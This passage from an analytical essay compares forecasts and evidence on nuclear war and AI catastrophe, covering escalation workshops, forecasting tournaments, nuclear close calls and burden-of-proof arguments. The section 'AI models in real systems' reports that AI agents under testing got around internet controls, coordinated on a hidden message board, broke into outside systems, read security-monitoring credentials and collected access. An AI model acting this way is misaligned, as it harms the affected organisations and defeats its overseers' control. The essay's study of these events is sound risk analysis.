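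Carnegie divided escalation into six thresholds, counting the initial crisis as the first. Participants estimated the chance that a conflict at one threshold would reach the next, and could also estimate the chance of skipping thresholds. They discussed how escalation might happen but did not share their numbers, so that nobody would copy anyone else. The table shows how the chance of reaching each threshold shrinks when a conflict skips none, both if every step has a 10 percent chance and if every step has a 1 percent chance.

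| Threshold after the initial crisis | Chance of reaching it at 10% a step | Chance of reaching it at 1% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more people die | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| The adversary puts nuclear forces on alert | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The United States uses a nuclear weapon | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
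| The adversary strikes a US state with a nuclear weapon | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

If all-out war takes five steps, giving each step a 10 percent chance makes the probability of war 0.1^5, or 10^-5, while giving each a 1 percent chance makes it 10^-10. A tenfold disagreement about each step thus becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about all-out war, which the Carnegie Endowment defines as a nuclear strike on a US state. Carnegie considers the difference between 10^-5 and 10^-10 real, because good forecasters can tell 10 percent events from 1 percent events. It sees little difference between 10^-10 and 10^-15, since anyone who gives either figure has dismissed the possibility.

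The participants' actual disagreement was far larger. For one of the Chinese crises, their estimates of the probability of all-out war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's estimate was about 9 percent, which means that if the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for all-out war would be eleven seconds. Another's estimate implied an average wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Multiplication alone does not explain a gap this wide. If both assumed that the conflict would reach all-out war by crossing every threshold in turn, their estimates must have differed by an average factor of 10,000 at each step, for example 62 percent against 0.006 percent.

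Knowing someone's field did not help to predict their answer. Nuclear specialists were no more worried than forecasters. Answers varied so widely that Carnegie could not tell whether crises with China were more dangerous than crises with Russia or North Korea.

Carnegie argues that the spread comes from real disagreement among informed people about escalation, not from forecasting, and that refusing to ask them for numbers would only hide it. That is probably true of much of the spread, but the exercise must have added to it. Some participants struggled with the idea of a conditional probability even after practising it. Carnegie set no time limit on a crisis, and forecasters indicated that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates, while some nuclear experts thought it would make little difference. Carnegie also counted any nuclear explosion outside a country's own territory as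 nuclear use, including a test at sea. Giving the same people the same crises a month later would have shown how much of the spread was noise.

### Sure of the route

A crisis can reach the last threshold by sixteen routes, because it can cross or skip each of the four thresholds in between. If all the routes were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.06. Most participants emphasised in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, yet their estimates implied, on average, a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that an all-out war would follow the route they thought most likely. They disagreed about which route that was, with five to eight different favourites for each crisis. For one North Korean crisis, a participant was 99.999 percent sure that any all-out war would come straight from the initial crisis, while another was certain that it would cross every threshold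 on the way.

At most one of the participants' favoured routes can be right for any given war, so many of them were overconfident, much as the officials in Friedman's survey were. The form may have contributed. Carnegie required estimates only for the five consecutive steps, and anyone who left the rest blank ruled out every other route. Carnegie rejects this explanation because, among participants who filled in at least one optional step, those who filled in more were no less sure of a single route. But that comparison leaves out everyone who filled in no optional steps.

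Carnegie cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use in 2022 if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Two advisers could both say 50 percent while thinking of different routes to nuclear war, and those routes would call for different precautions. Carnegie therefore recommends that officials who receive a forecast ask for the range of individual estimates behind it, and ask each adviser which route is most likely.

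### Agreement about where to intervene

Participants agreed more closely about which step would be most useful to make less likely. Carnegie calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if the chance of one step fell by 1 percent of its value. The answer equals the share of all-out war risk that passes through that step. If 80 percent of that risk passes through the last step, from American nuclear use to a strike on a US state, making that step 1 percent less likely cuts the total risk by 0.8 percent. This holds whether the total is one in 100 or one in ten billion, so people with enormously different estimates of the total risk can still agree on which step to make less likely.

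The rankings were fairly similar in all three workshops, with the last three steps highest on average. Part of this similarity follows from the definition, since most routes to a strike on the United States go through the upper thresholds. The rankings are also hard to use, because when Carnegie told participants which step mattered most by their own estimates, they often could not think of a practical way to make it less likely. They mostly recommended what they would probably have recommended anyway. Carnegie was more hopeful about preventing early nuclear alerts. Participants estimated a 40 to 45 percent chance that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 people had died, and governments can learn from past alerts.

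Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern with more people and a fixed deadline. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, or about 0.25 percent a year, and the median superforecaster said 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. They also asked how much six policies would reduce the risk, including a secure network for leaders to talk during a crisis and reviews of safeguards against accidental use. The experts thought all six together would cut it by half, and the superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42 percent.

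The two groups' estimates of the danger differed fivefold, but their estimates of how far the policies would reduce it were close. That agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because no government has tried the package. The groups were also further apart on single policies, with the experts expecting the communications network to reduce the danger by 25 percent and the superforecasters expecting 15 percent. The fivefold gap can be reconciled with Carnegie's finding that expertise made no difference, because Carnegie had about a quarter as many participants and an enormous spread of answers, so it could easily have missed a gap of that size.

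### The 2022 tournament

Carnegie's participants had one day and never saw each other's numbers. A longer debate might have brought their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor later used as evidence against AI estimates. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for persuasive explanations and, for distant outcomes it could not score, rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

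The table combines medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* and, for AI, from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject | Ratio |
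|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, their estimates of extinction risk differed about as much for nuclear weapons as for AI, although people have studied nuclear weapons for eighty years. Part of the nuclear disagreement was over how much smoke from burning cities would cool the climate. Disagreement within a group could be larger still. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent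 or more.

Which risk superforecasters ranked higher depended on how the outcome was defined. They thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Their 4 percent estimate for a nuclear catastrophe is about 0.05 percent a year, a fortieth of Gross's estimate. But a war could easily kill fewer than 800 million people and still be included in Gross's estimate.

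When the teams discussed nuclear war, they repeated the scholars' dispute over base rates. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. People with higher estimates tended to give more weight to Cold War near misses.

### Four months without persuasion

In the published version of the results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in the debate, despite the payments. If the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, we would expect each side to have treated the other's confidence as evidence and adjusted its forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that people instead looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely the longer it would be before a wrong forecast could embarrass them.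 They found, in support, that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

The same pattern has a more charitable explanation. Two people can expect the same AI progress over the next few years but disagree about what happens once AI surpasses humans, so their short-run forecasts would be similar and their long-run ones very different, without either person reasoning badly. The format also hindered discussion. Participants commenting on the results recalled waiting a week or more for replies and reading hasty notes from mostly anonymous teammates.

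People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. These threats are partly connected, since AI might help someone start a war or design a virus, but evidence about missile warning systems has little to do with evidence about training language models. The correlation therefore suggests that a general outlook influenced all the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up study by the institute that traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

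The groups also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The experts who stayed were therefore an unusual sample of their fields. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. But the superforecasters' advantage in this task came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than some readers thought that the lower estimates were better.

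### The first results

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both experts and superforecasters had assigned low probabilities to the results AI achieved, and the superforecasters' probabilities were lower than the experts'.

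| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios show how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to one. But all four depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, so together they may provide little more evidence than one alone.

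Overall, the experts did no better than the superforecasters. On questions within the experts' own fields the two groups were almost equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts were further off. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their advantage on AI may reflect a habit of expecting rapid change, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes an earlier set of forecasts in which AI experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters, who had expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022. Many of those forecasters thought a score above 20 percent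 extremely unlikely.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. This result is less damaging than it looks, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change does well on such questions until an unlikely event occurs or a quantity changes sharply. The same rule would have correctly predicted no nuclear war in every year since 1945 without providing any information about the risk.

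The institute sorted participants by their accuracy on 38 short-run questions and found that the accurate and the inaccurate gave much the same range of estimates for each risk by 2100. The short-run scores are therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe 0.38 percent or 3 percent for extinction from AI. Skill at short-run questions may not carry over to rare catastrophes, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, or the 38 questions, many of them easy, may have measured skill too crudely to show a relation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

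### The continuing panel

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) introduced the panel's 339 experts. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Researchers can score this forecast, unlike a forecast of human extinction.

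AI nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. METR measures the longest software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

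The panel's superforecasters have revised their views more than its experts have. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, superforecasters raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 by 0.39 points in nine months, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The institute will judge that such AI has arrived when most of the panel agree that it exists. This rule would give a clear answer even if people do not recognise human-level AI when they see it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

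### What misses on progress say about danger

A critic can argue that if forecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to something that happened within three years, their estimates for 2100 should not be trusted. A defender of high estimates can reply that the forecasters' errors were all underestimates of AI progress, so they may also have underestimated the danger.

The defender's reply is only partly right, because an estimate of AI catastrophe depends both on how soon powerful AI arrives and on how dangerous it will be. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. So superforecasters who accepted that they had been wrong about progress would raise their estimates more than fourfold,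 but their figure would still be a sixth of the experts'. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and mathematics tests are poor evidence about that.

The panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 allow a similar calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance would put the total risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent, and someone who gave it 80 percent would put it at 8.4 percent. On these experts' figures, seriously underestimating progress makes an estimate of the danger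 too low by a factor of two or three, which is far smaller than the difference between one in a million and one in ten.

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But that is another forecast about society, and Kokotajlo's record shows that skill at forecasting technology does not guarantee skill at forecasting society. The critic also infers too much from the bad forecasts of test scores. They are a reason to widen the range of estimates for 2100 in both directions, which makes a confident "very unlikely" as hard to defend as a confident 10 percent.

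### What averaging can remove

Combining forecasts improved them. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median of everyone's answers was better than a typical individual by about one standard deviation. Averaging works by cancelling errors that differ from person to person, so its value depends on how much the forecasters have in common. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

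σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, their geometric mean is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the mean is wrong by a factor of about five, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly reduce that. Researchers can measure this correlation only on questions with known answers, which excludes AI extinction, but participants who read the same few arguments and attend the same meetings probably share a good part of their errors. The tournament has also created a new source of shared error. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future forecasters who earn money by guessing each other's answers can now look up the published medians and stay close to them.

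When estimates differ as much as Carnegie's did, the result also depends on which average is used. Carnegie reported medians so that extreme answers would not dominate. But the mean is the right figure for a bet or a decision, and extreme answers dominate it. At a workshop of fourteen people, a single estimate of 9 percent lifts the mean above 0.6 percent even if the other thirteen all say zero. The mean then mostly reflects one person's opinion, while the median ignores that person almost completely, so neither represents a consensus.

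### Results that could change minds

Most near-term events cannot settle the dispute, because both sides forecast them similarly. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear explosion killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4 percent, and experts put it at 4.5 percent, so the outcome will not show which group to believe.

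A few questions are more informative. For example, the institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecasts by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Even the first result would be evidence more of who can forecast AI progress than of who can forecast its dangers.

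Smaller-scale harm is a more relevant test. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 31 percent chance by 2035, so a decade without one would be only mild evidence against them. Several such events would show that safeguards fail in practice, and should make someone who thinks AI is easy to control less confident. They would be weaker evidence on whether a failure could spread to a tenth of humanity, and some forecasters expect that early disasters would lead governments to act before one did. For nuclear war, the corresponding tests are events that could lead to it. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25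 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would double the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

A record of forecasts on rare events would be a better test for sceptics who think the probability of catastrophe exists but can't be known. The scoring calculation for Narayanan and Kapoor's example showed that about a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1 percent could reveal that a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent is estimating too high. Few people would answer that many questions, but AI systems could, and by 2026 they matched superforecasters on a standard set of short-run questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports. If the people and systems with the best records on bank failures, epidemics and coups also agreed about AI or nuclear war, these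 sceptics would have some reason to listen to them. If they disagreed as widely as everyone else, people who defend single figures ought to give ranges instead. Neither result would affect someone who thinks a unique event has no probability.

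## How far nuclear war and AI catastrophe are alike

An argument about nuclear war applies to AI catastrophe only if it depends on something the two risks share. The claim that a unique event has no probability depends only on uniqueness, so it holds for both risks or for neither. Most of the other arguments depend on features that differ between the two risks.

| Feature | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
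|---|---|---|
| Years of exposure | About eighty | A few, or none if today's systems are too weak to cause it |
| Physical mechanism of harm | Known from tests and from two destroyed cities | Several proposals, no agreement |
| Near misses | Dozens of candidates | Few candidates, all recent |
| Secrecy | Governments keep records closed for decades | Companies choose what to publish, sometimes within weeks |
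| Actors who adapt | Governments and armed forces | Governments, companies and possibly the AI itself |
| Stability of the hazard | Changes with crises, treaties and launch policies | Changes with each new model |
| Agreement on the event | Good, once someone sets a threshold | Poor, and people might not recognise a gradual loss of control |

The argument from years without a catastrophe works for nuclear war but not for AI. Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against any constant annual rate above 3.7 percent. If exposure to AI catastrophe began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, four years without one are equally strong evidence only against annual rates above 53 percent. If exposure has not begun, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance for the first year, which is just the rule's starting assumption.

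Doubts about the mechanism of harm apply mostly to AI. Baum cites a 1977 US government study that describes the blast, heat, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of nuclear explosions in detail. According to a study for the US Senate two years later, the effects that nobody can calculate matter at least as much. Even so, sceptics can dispute how likely a nuclear war is but not whether the weapons would kill people, whereas they can dispute whether AI has any route to catastrophe.

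### Close calls since 1945

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (*Too Close for Comfort*, 2014) describe thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. The causes include a faulty computer chip, a failed coup in Moscow and two confrontations between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the world has been lucky, because on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol. Tertrais (*“On the brink”—really?*, 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and denies that luck explains why disaster was avoided. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were careful, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents ranged from not so close to very distant.

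Both accounts give human judgement much of the credit, but they disagree about whether it is reliable. If most officers would have made the same decision, their judgement is a safeguard, but if most would have followed the protocol, the world was lucky in who was on duty. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. All but one recognised the error and ignored the order. This supports Tertrais's view, although a failure rate of one in thirty would be alarming where one person's mistake could start a war.

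Counting incidents cannot settle how likely nuclear war is. Suppose an analyst estimates the annual probability by multiplying the average number of incidents per year over eighty years by the chance, under Laplace's rule, that the next one leads to war. Thirteen incidents without a war give 13/80 × 1/15, or 1.1 percent a year. Tertrais's forty-nine give 49/80 × 1/51, or 1.2 percent. A longer list means more opportunities for war, but also more evidence that such incidents end peacefully, and the two effects almost cancel.

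Secrecy about how close incidents came to nuclear war therefore matters more than secrecy about how many there were. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who searched the archives for nuclear accidents, thought he had probably found "just the tip of the iceberg", according to *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*. Bennett suggests that a more complete list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk. But historians would also have to establish that the incidents were close, which is difficult even for famous ones. In *Able Archer*, Fraise and colleagues (2023) reviewed the scholarship on a NATO nuclear exercise of November 1983 and concluded that the question needs more research.

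### The Petrov alarm

Lewis and colleagues include Petrov's false alarm of September 1983, when a satellite system that had formally entered service only nine months earlier reported five missiles. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite's pictures. Petrov also thought the United States would not attack without warning, or with so few missiles. Investigators later blamed software that misread the signal in difficult light.

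Podvig praises Petrov's decision but thinks a nuclear war was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov reported, although the popular account credits his report with preventing one. The system had apparently sent the alarm automatically through the whole chain of command to the General Staff, which received such alarms with some regularity. If the General Staff had believed it, the country's leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which let a launch order pass through the system but did not launch anything. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In 1978 a radar commander, without telling his superiors, had run training data that showed a Chinese attack. The resulting alarm also reached the General Staff, but nobody started the launch procedure.

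The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice between these accounts matters.

| Step | Close-call reading | Podvig's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Another officer in Petrov's place confirms the attack | 50% | 50% |
| The command centres above him believe it | 50% | 10% |
| Leaders launch before any nuclear explosion | 40% | 1% |
| All three | 10% | 0.05% |

If one such alarm happens every forty years, the close-call reading adds 1 in 400 to the annual probability of nuclear war, and Podvig's reading adds about 1 in 80,000. Both columns have the same figure for Petrov's own step, so people who agree about his role can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 200. Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War is sensitive to this one case in the same way.

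Someone unsure which account is right should weight each by how likely it is to be true. A person who thinks Podvig's reading 80 percent likely would put the chance of war from such an alarm at 0.2 × 10 percent + 0.8 × 0.05 percent, or about 2 percent. To get it below 0.1 percent, she would have to be about 99.5 percent sure of his reading. The evidence hardly supports that much confidence. Podvig says that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and he grants that the system was technically capable of a launch on warning. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he called it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he called this likely. His argument justifies lowering the estimate a lot, but not dropping the incident from the calculation.

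The argument is also about Soviet procedure in 1983. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed, because the reasons for it haven't, but a similar alarm today might be more dangerous than Petrov's was.

Reinterpreting an incident can also change a model's estimates in unexpected ways. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely a leader is to launch after an alarm from a single case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Podvig doubts that President Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase that day, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated it to him the day after. With one alarm that ended peacefully, the method gave a one-in-three chance of launch. If no alarm ever reached a leader, it would give one in two. But the estimated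 frequency of such alarms would fall, so the total risk estimate could rise or fall.

### AI models in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and left each other messages in an internal software service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for answers. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate, counts about 1,200 agents using this improvised message board. The agents also entered OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read credentials there for a tool that monitors the company's security.

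Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during similar tests. Its staff had told the models, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, the company judged the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped once it identified its target as real.

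By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind about the first three. It now thought the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen real systems installed it. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

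Nobody can repeat September 1983 with a different officer on duty, but Anthropic could restart its models from points in the middle of an incident and see what else they might have done. The model that had stopped by itself went on attacking in most of its reruns, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped by luck. Lewis and colleagues disagree with Tertrais about whether such restraint is luck, and for AI an experiment can help answer that question. The experiments are limited because a model may behave differently in a reconstruction. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. However, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

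### Whether the break-ins were near misses

These incidents would count as near misses for AI catastrophe if the same behaviour could lead to mass death or a permanent loss of control, and luck or a fragile safeguard prevented that outcome. The behaviour would also have to be likely to recur in more capable models, or we could learn little about the future from the incidents.

Recurrence is the easiest of these to support. The newer Claude models still misbehaved in the simulations, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The problem is harder because AI agents can adapt. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software service, it unknowingly wiped the agents' message board, and they built another. Governments that own nuclear missiles also adapt to safeguards, but the missiles themselves don't.

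The route to catastrophe is much less clear. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond completing the exercise, coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. OpenAI's agents come closer to the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes, since some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But the group was still trying to pass a test. Anyone arguing that the group nearly caused a catastrophe would have to explain why such agents would go on to seek lasting control, and how they could keep it once people tried to shut them down.

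A last safeguard also failed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. The affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. As far as anyone can tell, greater harm did not follow because the models had no use for it. Several safeguards failed in 2026, but there was nothing comparable to the nuclear weapons of 1983, which were ready to launch and needed only a decision.

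The break-ins therefore resemble Concorde's burst tyres more than the Petrov alarm. They are evidence about the early steps of a chain like Carlsmith's, such as whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions and whether developers notice. They provide almost no evidence about the later step in which nearly all of humanity loses power.

How much such break-ins should change an estimate depends on what a person expected beforehand. Suppose someone gave a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, and thinks such break-ins are three times as likely if it is. Her estimate should rise to 25 percent. If she thinks careless testing would have produced them either way, it should barely change. That summer, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might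 be the last. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* found little new in it. A reader who already knew about each of the failures involved has less reason to revise an estimate than one who, like Cotra, was surprised.

Historians argued about how to classify nuclear incidents long after they happened, but AI researchers could agree on criteria in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As with nuclear incidents, the number that reach the higher levels will be more informative than the total.

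### The same premise for opposite policies

Egeland and Pelopidas argue for nuclear restraint on the premise that nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war, while Narayanan and Kapoor use the same premise about AI catastrophe to argue against restricting AI. Neither policy follows from the premise alone. A nuclear-armed government could use it to argue that nobody has shown its weapons to be too dangerous to keep, and an opponent of AI could argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe enough to build.

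People also draw opposite conclusions from estimates of risk. Baum observes that both sides of the disarmament debate appeal to risk, with supporters stressing how destructive a nuclear war would be and opponents stressing how many wars deterrence prevents. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10 to 25 percent and runs a company that builds AI, but someone else could take the same figure as a reason to stop building it.

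The missing premise is about who bears the burden of proof. If a risk can't be measured, nobody can show that it is large or that it is small, so whichever side bears the burden loses. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want restrictions, and call it "asymmetric" in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If someone used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would scrutinise those estimates just as closely.

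The best argument for this rule is that an unmeasurable danger is easy to allege and impossible to disprove. If such a danger were enough to justify a ban, whoever told the most frightening story would gain power, and the ban would prevent the experience that might show the fear to be mistaken. The people raising the alarm may also have their own interests. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI lost control of its models and took days to notice. But even a real incident can be a poor guide to which rules would help.

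The argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence and others would suffer the harm too. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and the internet, but the people who handled a security incident in July did not know what this meant. No outsider could have shown in June that anything was wrong. Even afterwards, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for only six days, and the company could redact their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If outsiders must prove the danger, a company benefits from not looking for it. Extinction would also be irreversible, and most of the people it threatens never agreed to the risk. OpenAI has accepted a limited version of this burden in its own policy, which experts told Fortune may have required it to pause development of the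 models involved (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

Similar reasons favour placing the burden on governments that keep nuclear weapons. They hold the secret records, and a war would kill people in countries that have no such weapons and no say in their use. Those who would place it on disarmament's advocates can reply that disarmament carries unmeasured risks too. Conventional wars might become more frequent, and in a crisis the first country to rebuild its arsenal would have a great advantage. Eighty years without nuclear war are weak evidence that deterrence is safe, but there is no comparable record for a world that has disarmed after learning to build the weapons.

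A general rule about the burden of proof can be tested by applying it to both risks.

| Who bears the burden | For nuclear weapons | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever would change the present situation | Advocates of disarmament | Developers of more powerful AI |
| Whoever uses the power of the state | Governments that keep the weapons | Governments that restrict development |
| Whoever exposes others to irreversible harm | Governments that keep the weapons | Developers of more powerful AI |

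Someone who distrusts state power could therefore agree with Egeland and Pelopidas as well as with Narayanan and Kapoor. The rule about change is less clear than it looks, because a developer could describe the present situation as one in which companies are free to build what they like. The rule about irreversible harm also has a gap, since disarming, or leaving AI to less careful developers, might expose people to such harm. To apply each rule, people have to judge which dangers are serious enough to consider, even if they say that the risk is unmeasurable.

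Whoever bears the burden of proof must also know how much proof is enough. According to Baum, physicists had not definitively ruled out igniting the atmosphere when the first atomic test went ahead. Podvig learned in an interview that the designers of the Soviet command system had set a numerical standard: an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A critic who thinks nobody can estimate such probabilities cannot ask governments or AI companies to meet such a standard, and must define "safe enough" in some other way.

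## How to decide without an agreed probability

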